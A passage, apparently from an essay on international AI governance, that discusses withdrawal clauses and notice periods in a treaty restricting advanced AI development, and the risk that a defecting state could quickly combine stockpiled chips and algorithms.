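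The calculation is based on what the departing state needs, but the remaining states also need time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure. This is one argument for the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A notice period also works only if the departing government respects it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in 2003 North Korea gave one day, claiming that it had served the rest before suspending its earlier withdrawal in 1993.

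A right to leave also becomes more dangerous the longer the agreement lasts. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that chips would accumulate under Plan A, along with published algorithms that nobody was allowed to use. A single defector could combine them and might have superintelligence within a week. Four months' notice would help other members little if they could not stop or match the defector by then. Members could require a departing state to give up its chips first, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. But a state that must disarm before leaving has much less protection against an enforcement body that has begun to abuse its powers.
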